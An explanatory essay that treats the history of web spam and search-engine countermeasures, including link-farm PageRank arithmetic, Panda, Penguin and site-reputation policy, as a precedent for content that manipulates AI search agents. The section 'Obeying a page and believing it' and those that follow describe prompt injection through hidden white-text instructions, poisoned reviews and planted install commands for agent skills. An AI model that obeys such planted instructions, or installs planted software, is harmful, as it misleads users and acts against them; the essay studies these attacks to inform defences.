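# Web spam and search-engine countermeasures as a precedent for content that manipulates AI agents

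## How search ranking, web spam and AI search agents work

Web spam consists of pages, links and text made to rank higher in search results than their value to readers justifies. It is almost as old as web search. Spammers have stuffed pages with popular search terms, built networks of sites solely to link to one another, and reviewed products they never bought, while search companies have worked to find this material and push it down. AI systems such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode now run searches for people, read the results and write an answer, and an industry has developed to produce content meant to win their recommendations. How useful the history of web spam is as a guide to this newer problem depends on how search engines and AI search agents work.

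### Crawling, indexing and ranking

A search engine answers queries from a store of pages that it gathered beforehand. Google describes three stages. In the first, programs called crawlers download pages and follow the links on them to find more. In the second, indexing, software analyses each page's text, title and images, groups pages that are nearly the same, and picks one to represent the group. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages. In the third stage, the engine responds to a query by selecting matching pages from the index and ranking them. Google uses hundreds of factors to rank pages and does not accept payment for a higher position.

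Spammers try to raise a page's position in search results. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) explains ranking in terms of relevance, which measures how well a page matches the query, and importance, which measures how popular the page is regardless of the query. A classic formula for relevance multiplies a word's frequency on the page by its rarity in the whole collection. If "kettle" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its frequency is 0.2. If 4 pages out of 40 contain the word, its rarity score is 10, and the page's relevance score for the query "kettle" is 2. Repeating the word until it fills half the page raises that score to 5. Importance comes largely from links. PageRank, the algorithm on which Google built its early reputation, gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. Spammers can manipulate both quantities because page owners write their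 own text and can, with some effort, arrange links to their pages.

The reason to bother is money, mostly. Castillo and Davison (2010), in *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of the field, point to user studies in which people scanned and clicked only the top few results. Visitors therefore follow position, and visitors bring advertising income, sales or commissions. The sums per sale were small. By one estimate that they cite, a spammer in 2005 could expect a few dollars for a sale through Amazon or eBay, about $6 for a sale of Viagra and $20 to $40 for a new member of a pornographic site. With returns like that a spammer needed millions of page views to stay in profit, and so needed techniques that were cheap to repeat. (Some people did it for politics. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's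 home page.)

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a site so that it ranks higher. Much of it is useful, since a clear structure and accurate titles also help readers. "Black-hat" SEO raises rankings by breaking the search engine's rules. People have never fully agreed on where honest optimization ends. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina counted as spam anything that lifts a page's rank without improving its true value, and by that test they thought most professional optimizers of the day were spammers. Castillo and Davison quote a test from 2001 that allows anything a site owner would still do if search engines did not exist. They add that spam and poor quality are separate matters, though they often occur together. For example, Google temporarily removed BMW's German site from its index in 2006, even though the site was not worthless.

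### The main kinds of web spam

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide the techniques into those that boost a page and those that hide the boosting from human eyes.

Term spam boosts a page's apparent relevance by loading its text, title, web address or descriptive tags with words that people search for. One example is a keyword tag that reads "buy, cheap, cameras, lens, accessories, nikon, canon". By 2005 search engines gave such tags little or no weight because of this abuse.

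Link spam boosts a page's importance in search ranking. A spammer might comment on a stranger's blog post, calling it a nice story and then linking to an online casino. A spammer can also build a link farm, a set of pages created to link to one another or to a target page to raise its rank. Others buy a lapsed domain name for the old links that still point to it. Google's current spam policies give the example of casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

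Hiding techniques keep visitors and human inspectors from noticing spam. White text on a white background is the crudest technique. Cloaking is more elaborate and shows one page to a crawler and another to people. In Google's example, the search engine receives a page about travel destinations while the visitor gets one about discount drugs.

In three hand-checked samples from crawls made in 2002 and 2003, spam made up 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of the web's content was spam. Their estimate is rough because the samples were small and raters differ over what counts as spam. More worryingly, when researchers sorted 31 million sites by PageRank into 20 bands, almost a fifth of the sites they checked in the second-highest band were spam.

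The 2005 scheme has no separate category for content farms, which are sites that mass-produce cheap articles to match common searches and earn advertising money. These sites don't need hidden text or fake links. They openly publish excessive numbers of articles with little substance. Google's rules now cover much the same behaviour under the name "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI tools write them.

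Fake reviews, a form of what Castillo and Davison call opinion spam, differ from all of these because they have to convince the shoppers who read them, though they may also raise a product's average score. A link farm, for example, is meant only for the ranking algorithm. Fake reviews may therefore be a better guide than link farms to content aimed at AI agents, which also read the text and weigh it.

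### A search agent at work

A search agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads the results and uses them to answer or act for a user. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten AI search products, five commercial and five open-source, and found that they follow a common sequence. Suppose someone asks such a system for a quiet electric kettle that will last.

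1. The system interprets the request and settles whether it needs the web at all.
2. It rewrites the request as one or more search queries, perhaps "quietest electric kettle" and "electric kettle reliability". At least eight of the ten products do this.
3. It sends the queries to a search engine, or to an index of its own, and retrieves pages. Outside content enters here.
4. It re-ranks what it retrieved and keeps the results that score best.
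5. It writes an answer, normally with citations, or takes an action such as starting a booking.

In practice, the steps repeat. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a particular drug. A page's content can therefore affect the next search as well as the answer. Google uses the term "query fan-out" for sending several related queries at once. For example, a question about a weedy lawn may produce separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

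*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which each result the model receives at step 3 has a web address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, where available, the text of the page. The publisher influences all of these. A snippet can even come from a description in the page's code that doesn't appear in the visible text. Some agents get less at first. In the test environment from *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a search returns only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent must choose which pages to open, so a good title makes a page more likely to be read. The model can also draw conclusions from the results as a group. For example, three sites that praise the same kettle seem to agree independently, even when one company runs all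 three.

Publishers cannot edit the queries an agent writes at step 2, but they can guess them and prepare a page for each. Google warns in its guide for site owners that doing this mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers breaks its spam rules.

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice, honest or not, of writing or placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier research showing that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source gets into an answer. A company can put these on its own site. It can also spread favourable posts across outside platforms that AI systems often cite, such as Reddit. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for oversight of GEO in *Position*. They give the hypothetical example of a retailer that hires a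 GEO firm so that its chairs come up when someone asks for the best office chair. They do not regard this as harmful in itself. The retailer may sell a good chair and describe it accurately.

Google tells site owners in its guide that many GEO "hacks" do not work and that chasing "inauthentic mentions" across the web helps less than they might expect, because its AI features rely on the same ranking and spam-blocking systems as ordinary search. Google has an obvious interest in people believing this, and the claim needs testing. Google still saw a need to clarify its spam policies. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that on May 15, 2026 Google amended its documentation to state that the existing policies also apply to AI-generated answers.

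### Obeying a page and believing it

The kettle shopper's agent might find a false article titled "The best electric kettles of 2026", which ranks a poor kettle first and reports noise measurements and a two-year durability trial that never took place. The publisher might also have added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to recommend the top kettle and mention no other. If the agent recommends the kettle because it follows this instruction as though it came from the user, the attack is called prompt injection. Without the instruction, the article may still succeed, because the agent may accept the noise measurements as real. An article that works this way is misleading content, which changes an agent's judgment through false or slanted evidence. From here on, the subject is misleading content without such instructions.

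Both prompt injection and misleading content have already appeared outside the laboratory. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report of commercial prompt injection, in which "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden prompts written to make assistants favour particular companies. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Bi and colleagues report that several chatbots then listed the nonexistent device among their top choices.

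Hidden commands and false facts need different defences. A kettle review has no reason to contain instructions to a machine, so a filter can look for them. A false noise measurement looks just like a true one, so it has to be checked against other information. Chen, Ren and colleagues stress that an agent can reject an instruction and still use a fabricated fact in its answer. They also compared two kinds of text hidden in the code of an otherwise harmless page: a command to the agent and a passage written as third-person evidence for a product. Averaged over 13 models, the command led to a recommendation in 0.3% of cases and the evidence in 2.4%. Both rates are very low, and a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, accounts for more than half of the gap. The comparison is good evidence that these models ignore hidden commands, but weak evidence that hidden falsehoods are much more dangerous. It did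 not test false evidence in a page's visible text, which is where the kettle article puts it.

### One answer in place of a list

When a search engine returns a list of links, the user judges the pages. Someone who searches for kettles sees about ten competing pages, each labeled with its site's name, and can skip one that looks like an advertisement. *GEO-Flag* (2026) contrasts this with a synthesized answer, in which the origin and authority of the information are harder to see.

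AI search tools usually let users see their sources, but few people seem to check them. OpenAI offers a Sources button and advises people to open a citation and check that it supports the answer. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above many of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which followed the browsing of 900 US adults for a month, found clicks on the cited sources in only about 1% of visits. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, also based on 900 US adults, reports fewer clicks on links when a summary appears. Neither result proves that summaries cause people to click less, since Google may show them for the very questions that a sentence or two can settle. The cause matters little to a manipulator, who benefits whenever readers don't check the sources. OpenAI also tells developers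 that its models often consult more sources than they cite, so even a reader who opened every citation might miss the page that influenced the answer.

AI answers also draw on different pages from those a person would have found through ordinary search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the domains that the Overviews cited were absent from the first page of ordinary results. Xu and colleagues infer that Overviews use a separate mechanism to choose sources. Query fan-out might produce the same pattern without one, since a page that doesn't rank for the user's own words could rank first for a derived query. It is unclear whether the change helps or hurts. Xu and colleagues rate the cited domains as more credible than the first-page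 results beside them, whereas *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a comparison over 14,212 queries, found that AI answers shift attention away from popular and institutional sites. It also found that the AI systems' sources vary more from one run to the next than ordinary results do, so a single check of what an assistant recommends is weak evidence of what it will recommend tomorrow.

AI search agents can also act on what they find. A person who reads a bad recommendation can still reject it, and in ChatGPT's restaurant bookings the user picks the restaurant and confirms the details. Other uses give the user less chance to reconsider. Chen, Ren and colleagues also tested requests for "skills", add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do, where the recommendation is an install command. If the agent has permission to run that command itself, it can install the planted software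 before anyone has read a source.

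## What search engines did against spam, and how spammers responded

Whenever search companies began ranking pages by a new signal, spammers learned to fake it, and the companies then had to discount the signal, police it or add another. In Castillo and Davison's account of the early rounds, spammers first stuffed text into their own pages, then built deceptive links between those pages, then planted links in other people's forums and wikis, and later posed as ordinary users to distort click records. Spammers did not know the ranking formulas in detail, so they tried to manipulate every signal they believed a search engine used.

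### From words to links

In the mid-1990s search engines ranked pages mainly by their text. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described the consequences in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), the paper that introduced Google. In November 1997, they wrote, only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed its own page among the top ten results for its own name. They also noted that some companies already specialized in manipulating search engines for profit.

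Brin and Page's answer was PageRank, since a page's owner can repeat a word more easily than get a respected site to link to the page. They thought that one variant, meant for personalized search, could make it nearly impossible to mislead the system deliberately. In this variant, rank flows out from a chosen page or group of pages instead of from every page on the web. A companion report, written with Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, called such rankings virtually immune to commercial manipulation. The four foresaw that people might buy links on important sites, but they expected the cost to keep this under control.

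PageRank did not stop spam. Google's *Detecting spam* says that spammers began paying each other for links once the PageRank paper was published. Castillo and Davison cite a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation. This was possible partly because ordinary PageRank gives every page a little rank to pass on, so anyone who can easily create many pages can use them to raise another page's rank. Buying links was also worthwhile whenever a link cost less than the visitors it brought were worth. Google's browser toolbar helped sellers set prices by showing a PageRank score out of ten for any page.

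Spammers also kept manipulating text. In samples that Castillo and Davison cite, 70% of pages in the .biz domain were spam, compared with 35% in .us and 20% in .com. Researchers looked for ways to discount bad links. One of these was TrustRank, which spreads trust outward from a hand-checked set of sites.

Meanwhile spammers had begun posting links in the comments on honest blogs. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to honour a tag called nofollow, which a site can attach to a link so that the link passes on no ranking credit. Makers of blog software began adding it to every link in a comment. This removed the reward for spamming sites that used the tag, but comment spam continued, since plenty of sites did not use it and software could post comments with almost no effort. The tag was also useful for separating advertising from endorsement. Google still allows people to buy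 and sell links, provided that the links carry nofollow or a newer tag, "sponsored".

Nofollow affects only the credit that passes through a link. The comment's text stays on the page, and an AI agent that reads the page will read it.

### J.C. Penney's links

The best-documented case of bought links concerns J.C. Penney, an American department-store chain. In the months around Christmas 2010, its site came first on Google for "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs", and ranked above Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage". David Segal of the New York Times asked Doug Pierce, a search consultant, to find out why, and reported the findings in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (2011). Pierce found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "casual dresses" or "little black dress" linked to Penney's main page for dresses. Many of these pages were on sites unrelated to clothing.

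Segal took the evidence to Google, whose staff then demoted Penney by hand. Penney's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on February 1, 2011, to 52 by February 10. For "living room furniture", it fell from first place to 68th within two hours. Penney denied authorizing the links and dismissed its search consultants. About three months later, it had regained much of its ranking.

Demotion was clearly effective once someone used it, but detection was weak. Google had caught Penney's site breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010, and had not checked afterwards whether the violations had stopped. Google said its automatic systems had begun to act shortly before the manual demotion, but by then Penney had ranked highly through the most valuable shopping weeks of the year. A three-month penalty may do little to deter a company that expects to be caught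 late or not at all.

### Demand Media and the Panda update

Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, was the best-known content farm. Daniel Roth's Wired article *The Answer Factory* (2009) described its method. The company's software used data on what people searched for, what advertisers would pay to appear beside those searches, and how many competing pages existed to estimate how much an article would earn over its lifetime. A freelancer then wrote the article for about $15. Roth put the company's output at 4,000 articles and videos a day.

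Demand Media went public in January 2011 at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. Four weeks later Google released an update that became known as Panda. To build it, Google had asked people to rate sites by answering questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card, or give a child medicine on its advice. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from the rest. Google said that Panda noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of US queries. It also said that Panda dealt with 84% of the few dozen domains that people had blocked most often using a browser extension. Google had not used the blocking data to build Panda, so this overlap is better evidence that results improved than the 11.8% figure, which only measures how many queries changed.

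Panda's first version missed eHow. After Google extended the update in April, Sistrix, a company that tracks search rankings, estimated that eHow had lost about two-thirds of its visibility on Google. Demand Media said that estimates of this kind overstated the damage. Its accounts show a slower decline than the ranking data would suggest:

| Year | Demand Media's reported result |
|---|---|
| 2010 | revenue of about $253 million |
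| 2011 | revenue of about $325 million |
| 2012 | revenue of about $381 million |
| 2014 | net loss of about $267 million, mostly from writing down the value of the business |

The totals understate the harm because they include the company's domain-name business, which brought in about two-fifths of its revenue in 2010. Later Google updates, competition and a shift to mobile phones may all have contributed to the eventual loss. The case suggests that a search engine can sharply cut a content farm's traffic, but that the firm behind it can go on for years, especially if it has other income. Anyone can still use Demand Media's basic method of picking topics by search volume and advertising value, and a language model can now write each article for far less than $15.

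### Punishing bad links, then ignoring them

In April 2012 Google released Penguin, an update against link schemes and keyword stuffing. Google said it noticeably affected about 3.1% of English queries. A site with many bad links pointing to it could now lose rank. Google reran Penguin only occasionally, so a site that had cleaned up its links might wait many months to recover.

Site owners don't control who links to them, so Penguin gave people a reason to aim bad links at their competitors. Optimizers called this "negative SEO". Owners who feared a penalty asked strangers to take links down, and some charged for it. In October 2012 Google released a tool that let owners list links they wanted it to ignore.

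In September 2016, Google began running Penguin continuously and described it as devaluing spam instead of demoting the whole site. A company that buys bad links now wastes its money, whether the links point to its own site or a rival's. The weakness is that spammers risk very little. If Google ignores a bad link, the buyer loses the price of the link and can try again, whereas J.C. Penney, when it was penalized, lost positions that it might have held honestly. A search engine can punish a site when it is confident of who is responsible, but ignoring the links is safer when it cannot tell whether the site or a rival bought them.

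### Learned filters and mass-produced pages

Engineers could not write a new rule by hand for every trick, so search companies turned to filters that learn from examples. In the usual method, as Castillo and Davison explain it, editors label a sample of pages as spam or not spam, engineers describe each page by measurable features, and a program learns which combinations of features predict the label. Much of the difficulty is in the labeling. Editors have to decide, for example, whether to mark the page that carries a deceptive link or the page that gains from it. Castillo and Davison compared search engines' public definitions of spam and found that they overlapped only moderately. A spam page can also differ very little from an honest one.

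Google has used a machine-learning system called SpamBrain since 2018. Google said SpamBrain detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and 200 times as many as when it launched. These counts are hard to interpret because either a better filter or an increase in spam would raise them, and they don't measure how much spam still reached users.

By 2024 language models could produce fluent pages in bulk. That March Google announced new policies against mass-produced content, reusing expired domains and renting out a site's reputation. It expected the policies, along with some ranking changes, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. In April it reported a 45% reduction, but it did not publish the data outsiders would need to check the figure.

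Google's policy on mass-produced content lists creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation as one form of abuse. Spammers have a reason to do this, since a filter that looks for thousands of similar pages on one site may miss a few on each of a hundred sites.

### Renting a good name

A spammer can also put a page on a site that search engines already trust. Google's *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, explains that Google uses a site's overall reputation as a ranking signal for every page on it, assuming that a good site's next page will probably be good too. Other things being equal, the same text therefore ranks higher on a reputable site than on an obscure one.

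A weak grocery site can pay a respected but unrelated site to host its pages. The hosted pages can then outrank a better grocer that has only its own reputation, and the weak site may appear twice in the results, once under each name. Search optimizers call this "parasite SEO". Google counted more than 1,000 user complaints about it before March 2024, and says the most common arrangement it sees is a coupon company working with a news publisher. The submission quotes a co-founder of one such company, The Savings Group, who said publishers could earn passive income by "leveraging the domain authority they already had".

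In 2019, Microsoft's Bing had compared renting out sections of a site to buying links. The comparison is a good one because in both cases a site sells the trust that its own work earned. But a rented section also carries the host's name and often its design, so readers may trust it more than they should, and ranking software may rank it too high. Rented sections are therefore a closer precedent than bought links for content aimed at AI agents, which may also give weight to a site's name.

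Google soon had to tighten the policy, because publishers and their partners could cite licensing deals, part ownership or editorial supervision as evidence that a section was really the publisher's own. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024), Google said that no degree of involvement by the host changed the third-party nature of the content. It also warned site owners that moving a penalized section to another folder or subdomain of the same site might count as evasion and bring wider penalties. Moving the section to a different established site could start the same problem there.

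Google enforced its site reputation abuse policy through "manual actions", penalties that a human reviewer applies to all or part of a site. Enforcement had reached Germany by January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) cites Christian Kunz, a German SEO blogger, who observed that a search for coupon codes used to return many news sites, but their third-party sections no longer appeared in the top results.

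### What search engines had to fight with

Google's first advantage was having its own index. Elizabeth Reid, its head of search, said in an affidavit that Google's software marks pages that show signs of spam before indexing, and that the company keeps only a fraction of the pages it has crawled (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, 2026). Much of the web's spam therefore never enters the index and cannot rank for any search.

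A search engine also has records of what people do with its results, such as which links they click and how long they hover over them. These records became a central issue in the US government's search case against Google, in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court called such data the raw material with which Google improves its search services, and "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage". One of Google's models, called Glue, uses 13 months of search logs, including the results people saw and how they responded.

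The court's findings concern search quality in general, but the same records could also help against spam. If a page ranks well and visitors keep abandoning it for the next result, something is probably wrong with it. Faking satisfied visitors takes more work than faking a link, because the visits have to look like those of many ordinary people. It is still possible, as Castillo and Davison warned. A false page can also satisfy real visitors if it is convincing, since a shopper who believes an invented durability test has no reason to go back and look for another review.

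Google's third defence is secrecy. In her affidavit Reid argued that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", because outsiders who learn how a signal works can get around it. She was objecting to the part of Judge Mehta's remedy that ordered Google to give qualified competitors information about every page in its index, including a spam score. Reid worried that the scores might leak. She said spammers already buy or hack legitimate sites and fill them with spam, and could use the scores to choose sites that Google considers low-risk. Notes in a trial exhibit from the US Department of Justice describe a similar risk for Tangram, a system that deals with the different features on a results page. Tangram was difficult to design, but according to the notes it would be easy to reverse engineer from Google's click and query data.

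Google has a commercial reason to make this argument, since the same secrecy keeps its methods from rivals. The specific danger Reid describes is still plausible, because a spammer with a list of scores could check a site before buying it without understanding how Google calculated them. Her more general statement goes too far. Links kept some value as a signal even though spammers knew Google counted them. That knowledge made links easier to game, and Google had to put more resources into telling good links from bad.

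The remedy matters for AI search because AI companies can benefit from it. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta defined the products it covers to include AI systems that answer questions on a wide range of topics, and he named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble qualifying each year. He required annual renewal because he shared Google's fear that some competitors might abandon their plans to compete and misuse the data. Google appealed in January 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that the European Union is requiring Google to supply rival search engines and AI chatbots with daily search records under the Digital Markets Act, a law that sets special duties for the largest online platforms. If these orders take effect as written, some of the information Google uses against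 spam will reach companies that have built search agents without two decades of search logs. The information will also be easier to steal because more companies will hold it.

The last of Google's defences was to demote sites, and American courts gave it a good deal of freedom to do so, more than European regulators have. In 2002 a company called Search King began brokering advertising links on sites with high PageRank. Google lowered Search King's PageRank score, and Search King sued. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case, ruling that such scores were opinions protected by the First Amendment.

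### Mistakes, and the European inquiry

Any filter strict enough to catch much spam will also demote some honest sites. Panda demoted Cult of Mac, a news site about Apple products, though the site recovered within days. Writers on HubPages, which hosted articles by many authors, lost traffic because of one another's articles, since Google judged the site as a whole. HubPages then gave each author a separate subdomain, and some authors regained their traffic.

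A more recent case is HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers and other household products. In its submission to the British authority, Google presents HouseFresh as a success for the site-reputation policy. It says that sites abusing their reputation had outranked HouseFresh since late 2023, and that HouseFresh's traffic recovered once Google began to enforce the policy. But Google's source for the recovery is a LinkedIn post whose title refers to HouseFresh's "post-HCU decimation". HCU stands for "helpful content update", which Google ran in September 2023. So HouseFresh may have lost traffic at least partly because of Google's own attempt to raise quality. Both causes could have contributed, and the timing of the recovery is not enough to tell them apart.

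Publishers complained that the site-reputation policy caught the wrong sites. Sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, which earn a commission on sales, are ordinary sources of income for a newspaper. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight. Google answers that publishers may still sell promotion aimed at their own readers, and that the penalty falls only on the offending section. In Google's view, the lost income came from selling a ranking boost that neither buyer nor seller was entitled to. The two positions are hard to reconcile because the same coupon page can both serve a newspaper's readers and exploit its reputation, so Google has to judge the publisher's main reason for hosting it.

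On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act into whether Google's site reputation policy treated publishers fairly. SBC News' *Google hit with EU probe over suspected demoting of news sites* (2025) reports that the Commission aimed to finish within 12 months and stressed that opening the case was not a finding of wrongdoing. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Google offered changes in May 2026. On August 28, its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that manual actions under the policy would stop affecting searches made in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

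Within the EEA, Google may now treat a third-party section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Outside the EEA, the old penalty remains. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) compares the European approach to withdrawing a subsidy, because the section loses the advantage of its host's name but is not demoted further. Google made much the same change with Penguin in 2016, though this time a regulator prompted it. The approach also has a similar weakness, since a separated section does not lose the main site's ranking signals at once, according to the explanation reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). A company that rents space for a short campaign might finish before the separation takes full effect.

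Google also explained more clearly how its reviewers decide. They consider whether a section matches the host site's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. A newspaper's coupon section will probably pass if the newspaper helps select the coupons, labels the section as commercial and links to it from the home page. An unsigned article about CBD oil probably won't pass if a business publication copied it from a marketplace and doesn't link to it from the rest of the site. These distinctions are sensible, but applying them takes human judgment, and Google describes such reviews as rare.

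Google avoided a fine, at least for now. It says it stands by the policy and has adjusted only its enforcement. But a Commission spokesman quoted in Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had unfairly penalized publishers. He said the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new rules.

### How well the defences worked

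Most figures on how well these measures worked come from Google, which chose what to count and when to publish. The evidence of how spammers adapted is much better, because outsiders could see the new kinds of spam themselves.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, is the most useful independent check. For a year from October 2022, they repeatedly ran 7,392 product-review queries on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which returns Google's results. They measured how heavily each page was optimized for search engines, whether it carried affiliate links and how complex its text was. For comparison, they also ran a basic retrieval system over a large collection of web pages.

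Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews that search engines returned did. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more optimized and carry more affiliate links, and they showed signs of lower text quality. Google's updates reduced spam, though usually not for long. Its results improved somewhat over the year and compared well with its competitors' results. Even so, Bevendorff and colleagues judged that search engines seemed to be losing to spammers on product reviews.

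Google fairly objected that product reviews are a narrow part of search. Affiliate links and simple prose are also imperfect signs of spam, since a careful tester may depend on affiliate links for a living and simple prose can be accurate. The study could not show what the results would have looked like if Google had done nothing. But recommendations in product reviews earn money directly, and people who shop through an AI agent will ask it to read these reviews. If the leading search engine's results for product reviews were mostly affiliate content after two decades of defence against spam, a search agent that takes its pages from such an engine starts with a biased sample.

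The study ended before the policies of 2024, and the newer outside evidence is more limited. Kunz's observation about German coupon searches suggests that manual actions changed what people saw, but it covers only one type of query. The British competition authority found that some publishers lost significant traffic and revenue after the site-reputation policy, which confirms that the penalties had an effect. Neither finding shows whether searchers ended up with better pages. Google's split enforcement now offers a chance to find out, because the same rented section can be penalized in results shown in Boston but not in Berlin.

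## What theory says about fake links and fake identities

Spammers got around one ranking signal after another, but the historical record cannot show whether search companies used the wrong formula or whether no formula would have worked. Computer scientists and economists have studied that question mathematically. They can calculate what a spammer gains from fake links, and they have proved that a large class of scoring methods must fail against fake identities.

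### How PageRank assigns rank

PageRank gives every page a score, its rank, by this equation:

r(i) = b × [sum of r(j)/L(j) over all pages j that link to i] + (1 − b)/n

Here r(i) is the rank of page i, L(j) is the number of links on page j, and n is the number of pages on the web. The sum in brackets is the rank that other pages pass on. A page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page with ten links carries a tenth of that page's rank. The damping factor b, usually 0.85, reduces the rank passed through each link. The last term, (1 − b)/n, is a small amount of rank that every page receives, even if no other page links to it.

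The equation describes someone who wanders the web, following a random link on the current page with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumping to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's rank is the share of time this person spends on it. If every page has at least one link, the ranks add up to 1, and the average rank across n pages is 1/n.

A page with no incoming links has a rank of only 0.15/n, but a link farm can combine the rank of thousands of such pages by linking them all to one page.

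### What a link farm gains

Suppose a spammer builds M farm pages that link only to a target page, and the target links back to all of them and to nothing else. Let t be the target's rank, f the rank of each farm page, and x the rank that reaches the target through links from outside the farm, after damping. Each farm page receives an equal share of the target's rank plus the free amount:

f = b × t/M + (1 − b)/n

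The target receives the outside rank, the damped rank of all M farm pages and its own free amount:

t = x + b × M × f + (1 − b)/n

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for t gives:

t = x/(1 − b²) + [b/(1 + b)] × (M/n) + 1/[(1 + b)n]

The last term is about half the rank of an average page, which hardly matters once the farm has more than a few pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, reached the same formula and proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target more rank if the spammer cannot change how much rank arrives from outside the farm.

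With b at 0.85, the first term multiplies outside rank by about 3.6. Rank that reaches the target flows out to the farm pages and back, losing 15% each way, so about 72% returns. The same share returns on each later round trip, and the total, including the original rank, comes to about 3.6 times the original. The second term is the rank the farm produces without any outside links. From this term alone, a farm of 1,000 pages gives its target about 460 times the rank of an average page and about 3,000 times the rank of a page that nobody links to.

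Even so, 460 times the average doesn't put a page near the top, because rank is very unevenly spread. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) studied 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. The top 86 sites held 5% of all PageRank and the next 665 held another 5%, so a site in the second group had roughly 2,300 times the average. By the formula above, a spammer would need a farm of about 5,000 sites to match it. That was less work than it sounds, because the data counted each host name as roughly one site, and the owner of a single domain can create host names for free. One spammer had made a separate host for each camera case, with names such as buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case.camerasx.com.

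Farm owners can also gain by cooperating. Two separate farms of 1,000 pages each give their targets 460 times the average rank. If the two targets link to each other and drop the links back to their own farm pages, the formula in *Link Spam Alliances* gives each target 851 times the average. The targets no longer pass rank to farm pages, where it is of no use to the spammers. In larger groups, cooperation doesn't always benefit every owner. In an example with ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages, every owner gains if all the targets link to one another, but if the targets link in a ring, the owner of the largest farm loses rank and would do better to leave or to charge the others for staying.

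A search engine can look for the link structure of an efficient farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a test that withdraws the free amount from all pages except known good ones and checks how much of each page's rank disappears. On the AltaVista data, it flagged 25,000 sites, about 95% of which were targets of very large farms. But the test misses a target that gets most of its rank from outside links.

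### Starting all rank from vetted pages

TrustRank removes the free amount from everyone except a set of vetted "seed" pages. The random wanderer now jumps only to a seed, so each of S seeds receives (1 − b)/S and every other page receives nothing. A farm page's rank falls to b × t/M, and the target's rank becomes:

t = x/(1 − b²)

The number of farm pages no longer affects the result, so a farm of a million pages does no more for its target than a farm of one.

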